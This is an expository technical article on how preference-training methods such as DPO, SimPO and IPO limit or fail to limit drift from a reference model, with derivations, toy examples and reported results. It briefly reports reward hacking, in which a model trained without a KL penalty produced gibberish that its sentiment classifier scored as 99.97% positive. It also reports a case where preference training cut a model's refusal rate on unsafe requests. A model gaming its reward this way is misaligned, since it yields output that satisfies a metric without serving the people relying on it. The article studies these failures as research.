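# Drift in preference training without a reference model, and the settings used to limit it

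## Preference training, reference models and drift

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. It usually comes after the model has learned to follow instructions. Many preference methods keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and use its probabilities in the training loss, the number that training reduces. Other methods save memory and computation by omitting the reference model, but nothing in their loss refers to the model that training started from.

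### How a model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Since the product soon becomes tiny, practitioners add logarithms instead:

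$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y_t$ is its token at position $t$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has probability 0.04 and log-probability −3.2 (logarithms here are natural). A response of a hundred tokens at 0.5 each has a probability below $10^{-30}$, but its log-probability is about −69, which is easier to work with.

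Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises this log-probability for demonstrations, which are responses the model should imitate. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT teaches format and basic instruction-following, while preference training works mostly on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. He illustrates their combined effect with two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had neither stage, completed a phrase about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continued with unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the full sequence, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Preference training normally starts from the SFT model, and the reference model is normally a copy of that model.

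### Preference pairs and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen ($y_w$, for "winning") and one marked rejected ($y_l$, for "losing"). In the usual recipe, the SFT model generates both responses and a person picks one. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, though they don't compare very consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), labelers chose the most positive of four story continuations, and two labelers agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

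To turn such choices into something a computer can optimise, most methods assume that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one response:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

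The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards. Developers can train a separate network, the reward model, to assign the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

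### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy against the reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard objective subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

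The first term is the average reward over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. KL divergence, defined below, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues shows why people use the penalty despite this drawback. They trained a model without it to write positive text, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The model answered unrelated prompts with the same string of gibberish, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output didn't fix the problem. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores were unreliable on text unlike anything a person would write. Ziegler and colleagues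 therefore used the penalty to keep some randomness in the output, hold the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and keep the text coherent and on topic.

Even with a flawless reward model, training would still need a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. Even if that response is the best one, a model that can write nothing else is a poor language model. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as a flaw in maximizing reward alone, separate from any error in the reward.

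Like the older papers, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says the penalty protects against reward hacking (high scores for bad output) and preserves variety. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says it also preserves prior knowledge. The gibberish experiment can't support that claim, because Ziegler and colleagues examined the coherence of short continuations and did not test what else the model could still do.

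### KL divergence in a small example

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is how much higher a response's log-probability is under $p$ than under $q$, averaged over responses drawn from $p$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

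Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. People like B, and after training the policy gives 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. The divergence of the policy from the starting model is

$$0.17 \log\tfrac{0.17}{0.50} + 0.76 \log\tfrac{0.76}{0.30} + 0.07 \log\tfrac{0.07}{0.20} \approx -0.18 + 0.71 - 0.07 \approx 0.45 \text{ nats}$$

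KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different value, 0.47. The RLHF penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses, while forward KL averages over the starting model's.

The trained probabilities in this example are the exact optimum of the RLHF objective when B has reward 1, A and C have reward 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Other values of $\beta$ give other optima:

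| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00008 | 0.9999 | 0.00003 | 1.20 | 5.80 |

The last row is a small example of Korbak's collapse. Reverse KL barely reflects how complete the collapse is, because it reaches only $\log(1/0.30)$, or 1.20, when the policy always answers B. Forward KL has no such limit and keeps growing as the probabilities of A and C approach zero.

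### From the objective to the DPO loss

RLHF is laborious: it needs a reward model, and it needs fresh responses from the policy throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. Their method, DPO, starts from a known formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, the formula behind the table above:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

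The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response, which is infeasible. Even for the 24-token continuations in the 2019 sentiment experiments, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives more than $10^{112}$ possible responses.

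DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the difference can be calculated from the probabilities before and after training. In the three-response example, $0.5 \times [\log(0.76/0.30) - \log(0.17/0.50)]$ comes to 1.0, which is B's lead in reward over A.

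What remains is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

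Here $\Delta_w$ is the gap between the policy's log-probability for the chosen response and the reference model's, and $\Delta_l$ is the same gap for the rejected response. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now consists of preference pairs. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference model. A factor called the gradient weight shrinks the update from a pair as the policy comes to rank it correctly. The formula has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as implicit, since it enters only through the reference model's log-probabilities in $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$.

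Rafailov and colleagues tested how well this works by training models to write positive endings for film reviews, a task where they knew the true reward. They plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model for 22 training runs of several methods. At a given divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The task was narrow, and the model, GPT-2-large, is tiny by present standards.

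### What drift means

Drift here means movement of the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model, whether or not that movement is wanted. KL divergence measures it. People also use the word for changes in a model's weights and for lost capabilities, but neither is a reliable proxy for a change in output probabilities.

Preference training without a reference model can leave most of a network's weights almost unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training and counted the weights that stayed the same to within $10^{-5}$. SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model, left 86.5% of the weights unchanged in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO, which does, left 81.4% unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The models and data differ, so these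 figures don't show which method changes fewer weights.

The unchanged weights may also be due as much to rounding as to training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced the same pattern in their own reinforcement learning runs to a 16-bit number format too coarse to record small updates. When they repeated the training in 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but no weights were left unchanged.

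Loss of abilities, called catastrophic forgetting, is more closely linked to drift, but the link is still loose. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image network on two tasks, trained it further on one of them, and measured how much of the other it forgot. A curve fitted to forward KL on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the share explained by forward KL fell to 71%, which they attributed to noisy estimates.

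*Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives reason to doubt that noise is the only explanation. It reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit with that correlation explains only about a quarter of the variation in lost performance, and some models with larger divergence forgot less. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning of forgetting, but it can't replace testing the model's abilities directly.

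A low divergence is not always good either, since a policy with zero divergence is the same as the starting model and has gained nothing from training. In the human-labelled version of the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats, which means that a typical continuation from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations 88% of the time. Preference training is meant to cause some drift, and the difficulty is getting the wanted changes without many unwanted ones.

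When the loss includes a reference model, developers have at least one setting for limiting drift, $\beta$. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model and reported that KL divergence stayed low anyway. They attributed this to a small learning rate, preference data that covers many kinds of tasks, and the robustness of large language models to new training. Their experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. What limits drift when the loss no longer includes the starting model, and how reliable is that limit?

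## What a reference model restrains and what it leaves free

For a single preference pair, the reference model in DPO affects only the size of the update, not its direction. The gradient of the loss shows why, and also which kinds of drift the reference model cannot limit.

### The gradient weight

Write $m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for the policy's margin on a pair, and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's margin on the same pair. The quantity $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ in the DPO loss equals $m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the loss for one pair is

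$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen, so $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a constant and has no gradient of its own. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\mathrm{ref}} - m_\theta)\big)}_{\text{gradient weight}}\; \nabla_\theta\, m_\theta$$

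Training moves against the gradient, so each pair's update raises that pair's margin. The reference model appears only in the gradient weight, so *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "data weight adjuster".

When training starts, the policy and the reference model are usually identical. Then $m_\theta = m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the weight is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ on every pair, however well or badly the model ranks it. As the policy's margin passes the reference model's, the weight shrinks at a rate that depends on $\beta$:

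| Gain in margin since the start (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.000000002 | 0.12 |

A large $\beta$ restrains the policy because a pair's updates fade after its margin grows only a little. If $\beta$ is divided by ten, the margin must grow ten times as much before the updates fade to the same degree. The margin can easily grow by tens of nats when responses are long. For example, if every token in a 300-token response becomes 10% less probable, the response's log-probability falls by about 32 nats.

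A pair's weight can also rise above 0.5 when updates from other pairs push its margin below the starting value. That pair then counts for more in later updates, which tend to restore its margin.

### A separate target for each pair

A logistic loss without a reference model has the weight $\sigma(-\beta\, m_\theta)$, which is 0.5 when the policy gives both responses the same probability. In DPO, the weight is 0.5 when the policy's margin equals the reference model's, so that point differs for each pair. Suppose the starting model gives one pair a margin of +12 nats and another a margin of −12, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The reference-free loss starts with weights of 0.23 and 0.77, so it concentrates on the pair that the model ranks wrongly. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on both, and the same improvement in margin lowers either weight equally. The reference model thus sets a separate target margin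 for each pair, whereas SimPO uses one target for all of them.

These separate targets also offset a bias towards length. Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, since every token lowers the sum. If a chosen response has 300 tokens and a rejected one has 200, both averaging −1 nat per token, the margin is −100 nats purely because of length. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reference-free loss on these sums gives the pair a weight of almost 1 and keeps raising the longer response's probability until the gap closes. If the chosen response is the shorter one, the margin is +100 nats and the pair has almost no influence. In DPO, the reference model's margin contains the same 100 nats, so they cancel.

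The cancellation is exact only at the start of training. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability per token on held-out data. It was 0.82 for a model trained on summed log-probabilities without a reference model, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which divides by length explicitly.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, isolated the reference model's contribution more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three losses that differ only in what they subtract from the policy's log-probability. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, using the version that corrects for length:

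| Training loss | What it subtracts | Score | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.57 | 205 |
| DPO | Starting model's log-probability given the prompt | 16.25 | 359 |
| "Likelihood" | Starting model's log-probability without the prompt | 13.63 | 389 |
| Reference-free | Nothing | 12.84 | 745 |

The "likelihood" loss corrects for how improbable a text is in general, but it doesn't compare the policy with the starting model's answers to the prompt. Its outputs were still almost as short as DPO's, so much of the reference model's control over length seems to come from this general correction. The prompt-specific comparison seems to help too, since DPO scored 2.6 points higher, although each row is a single model at its best $\beta$.

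The best $\beta$ for the reference-free loss was 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. At 100, a margin of 0.05 nats in the right direction brings a pair's weight below 0.01, so each pair stops having much effect on training almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the large value works because it favours more random output, which helps prevent degeneration.

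### Premature satisfaction

A target based on the reference model is less helpful when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. For example, a reference margin of −3 means that the reference model made the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and a policy margin of −1 means that the policy has cut this to 2.7 times. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO weight is $\sigma(-3+1) = \sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, while a reference-free logistic loss has a weight of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. DPO has almost stopped training on this pair, even though the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

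Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give this example and call the problem premature satisfaction. A $\beta$ of 1 is high for DPO, but the weights depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the margins, so margins of −30 and −10 at $\beta = 0.1$ give the same weights.

Reference models often rank preference pairs wrongly. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even the version already trained with SimPO had a negative reference margin, meaning a wrong ranking, on about 45% of pairs, and the other two had more. These errors lead to a gap between the accuracy of DPO's implied reward and that of the policy's own rankings, which Liu and colleagues found in their trained Mistral model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implied reward (the policy's log-probability minus the reference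 model's, times $\beta$) ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy's own log-probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, up from 43.5% before training.

Some of these errors come from length, since a good long answer can have a lower log-probability than a bad short one. But Meng and colleagues averaged log-probability per token and still found the wrong order in almost half of the pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, so length doesn't explain all of the errors. When Yuan and colleagues treated negative reference margins as zero, benchmark scores rose, so at least part of the suppressed training signal was useful.

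### Both responses can become less probable

The DPO loss depends on the difference between how far the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities have moved from the reference model, so it leaves each free to move as long as the difference stays the same. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that during training the chosen response loses 20 nats of log-probability and the rejected response loses 40. The loss falls from $-\log\sigma(0) \approx 0.69$ to $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 20) \approx 0.13$, even though the chosen response has become about 485 million times less probable. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had gained 20 nats and the rejected one had not changed.

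Since probabilities sum to 1, any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose together must go to other responses. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C start with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the only training pair marks B as chosen and C as rejected, a policy with probabilities 0.969, 0.030 and 0.001 makes B 30 times as probable as C, up from 1.5 times. At $\beta = 0.5$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, but the policy now almost always answers A, which is not in the training pair.

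Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To find out where the probability goes, they reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single pair. The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

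| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with opposite or different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable (the gains went to "yes" in other spellings) |

Vector arithmetic explains this seemingly paradoxical result. A language model scores each token by taking the dot product of an internal vector for the context and a vector for the token. Suppose each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with Yes at +1, No at −1 and Never at −2. An update that favours No over Never moves the context vector in the direction of No minus Never, which is $-1 - (-2) = +1$. After a step of that size, the scores of Yes, No and Never change by +1, −1 and −2. No has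 gained on Never, as intended, but only the score of Yes has risen. When two responses are similar, the part their vectors share cancels, and the update can favour a response quite different from either.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that estimates this effect from the model's internal vectors. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the context vectors along the chosen response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

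$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly and that the chosen one is more likely to lose probability. Although the derivation treats the context vectors as free parameters, which they aren't in a real network, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement.

Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Instead, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop.

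Later work found the same fall on standard preference data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses in a test set were much lower after DPO. It attributes the fall to pairs whose two responses have similar meanings, which current methods of building datasets tend to produce. By 2026 the problem had prompted several new losses. Yuan and colleagues list DPO-Shift and BDPO, which limit or rebalance the influence of the rejected response, and APO, which constrains how far each response's probability can move.

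A falling probability is not proof of damage, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, recount an argument that some fall is inevitable. If the starting model has already been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, they resemble samples from the reference model. The average of $\Delta_w$ over such samples is

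$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the negative of the forward KL, so it starts at zero and can only fall when the policy moves. In their experiments, quality rose at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only after they had lost more.

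Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, add that the best response may not be in the data, in which case training should shift probability to it from the chosen responses. They simulated 100 possible responses described by 16 shared features, with preference pairs drawn from only 50 of them and the best response among the other 50. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best one. In a second simulation the responses shared no features, so the pairs contained no information about unseen responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although any of them could have been bad. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how well the model generalises from the pairs, which the loss doesn't measure.

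### Near-certain preferences weaken the penalty

In the RLHF objective from which DPO derives, a large $\beta$ should keep the optimal policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this protection disappears when the labels all point one way. Suppose people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the formula for the optimal policy becomes

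$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, a preference of 80% multiplies the reference model's ratio by 4, and a preference of 99% multiplies it by 99. A preference of 100% makes the ratio infinite however large the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is, so the optimal policy never gives the rejected response.

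Datasets often show unanimous preferences, although people rarely agree completely. If a dataset contains a single judgment on a pair, the observed preference is 100% even when one person in five would disagree. The DPO loss has no minimum for such a pair. It keeps falling as the margin grows, and the gradient weight approaches zero without reaching it. A larger $\beta$ makes the updates fade sooner, but they don't stop at any margin.

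According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF has some protection against drift because its separate reward model never fits the data perfectly. A perfect fit would need infinite rewards, but a real, regularised reward model gives finite ones, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this accidental safeguard because it has no separate reward model.

They tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible responses and three preference pairs that ranked them in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps DPO always gave the top response a probability of 1, at every strength of penalty they tried. Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

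$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(m_\theta - m_{\mathrm{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is lowest at a finite gain in margin over the reference model, 5 nats for $\beta = 0.1$, and it pushes the margin back down if it goes beyond that. In one test, a policy trained with IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

A toy policy with three parameters can reach its optimum, but a language model generally doesn't in a short run. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the KL divergence at the end of training still clearly depended on $\beta$ for both DPO and IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument therefore applies to DPO with unlimited training, and in practice the length of training also limits drift. They mention early stopping as a remedy. The language-model experiments also support their comparison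 of the two losses, since IPO generally reached a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same setting and lost less quality.

A finite target margin doesn't always protect abilities unrelated to the preference data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with either DPO or IPO, clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. The paper attributes the losses to KL regularisation failing in both methods. If that is right, one-sided labels can't be the only cause, because IPO was designed to cope with them.

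### Responses that appear in no pair

DPO evaluates the reference model only on the responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues prove that this can leave the reverse KL divergence unbounded, even if training fits the data almost perfectly. Their example has three responses, but the reference model can produce only two of them, so the third never appears in a pair.

Suppose the ideal policy gives the first two of three responses probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. A policy that gives them 0.54 and 0.36 has the same ratio between them and therefore the same DPO loss. The other 0.10 goes to the third response, which has zero probability under the reference model, so the KL divergence is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly point out that if the data covers only two of three responses, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss, and these policies differ in how much probability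 they give the third response.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can be large. If the reference model's probability for the third response is $10^{-30}$, moving 0.10 of the policy's probability there contributes about 6.7 nats, and moving half of it contributes about 34 nats. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, provided the ratio of the first two responses' probabilities doesn't change.

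RLHF avoids this problem because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy. As soon as the policy starts to give the third response, that response enters the penalty. Song and colleagues derive a limit from this. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose own penalty is zero. Its penalty therefore can't exceed what it gains in reward. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, and

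$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 20 nats. This limit depends on the rewards being bounded and on training finding the optimum. Because it applies to an average over responses, some individual responses can still become far more probable than before.

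To see whether the missing limit matters in practice, Song and colleagues compared DPO with a version that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Model size | Method | KL from the reference model (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
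| 1.4 billion | DPO with sampled KL penalty | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO with sampled KL penalty | 49.0 | 50.5% |

With training extended to five passes over the data, the sampled penalty also held down the larger model's divergence better than DPO alone. These results show that DPO allowed a lot of drift that brought no benefit, since the models that drifted less wrote better summaries. They don't demonstrate the infinite divergence in the proof, which requires a response that the reference model can never produce.

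### How strong the restraint should be

The reference model restrains drift imperfectly, but its strength still matters. Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$ while training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for three epochs, or passes over the data. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The table gives each model's AlpacaEval 2 score and the share of held-out pairs that its own probabilities rank correctly:

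| β | Mistral 7B: score | Mistral 7B: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B: score | Tulu 2 7B: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

The best values, 0.01 and 0.02, are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects used with the same models. Halving the best value pushed Tulu 2 below its starting score, and halving it again made its output degenerate. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also did best at 0.02, and its output became degenerate at 0.001. The safe range is narrow and differs between models, so a value that worked for one model may ruin another.

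In both models, ranking accuracy kept rising after quality had started to fall. Correcting every wrongly ranked pair is therefore a poor goal in itself, which weakens the objection about premature satisfaction. Correcting some of the pairs that DPO leaves wrongly ranked may cause more drift than the improvement justifies.

Liu and colleagues also found that as $\beta$ fell, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed by extreme amounts. Among common tokens, the one that marks the end of a response lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers. Because the DPO loss adds up the log-probabilities of a whole response, it can't prevent the probabilities of a few tokens from changing greatly while the rest hardly change.

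The reference model doesn't have to be a copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger ones, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, and reported the best score over several values of $\beta$:

| Reference model | Score when training Mistral 7B | Score when training Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
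| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model improved with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2) and did worse with the reference from the other family. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 ended below its starting score and became degenerate at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model must resemble the model in training, but two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule.

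With a reference of this kind, the gradient weights no longer start at 0.5, and the loss no longer contains the starting model. The best $\beta$ in the two successful combinations was 1.0, which makes the weight drop quickly once the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's. The policy therefore trains mostly on pairs that the reference model separates better than the policy does. Mistral 7B's final score was close to the 20.55 that its new reference model scores on the same benchmark. The gain seems to come from better target margins, and it is not evidence that the reference model limited drift from the starting point. Pan and colleagues use the same effect in Pre-DPO, where the reference is a copy of the policy already trained on preferences.

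### Quality can peak early despite a reference model

Over-optimisation was a known problem in RLHF before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the second model and measured how the gold score changed. Because the second model has errors, pushing its score too far can lower true quality. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might seem to avoid this problem.

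Rafailov and colleagues found that models can drift far enough to get worse even when the loss includes a reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using three such losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones at several points during a single epoch. As KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell. With weak restraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models were at their best after only a quarter of the epoch. They then drifted further and wrote worse summaries, even though they had not yet seen most of the data.

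Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The experiments date from 2024 and use small models, so the exact point of the peak is weak evidence of where larger models would peak. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with a dataset of dialogue preferences.

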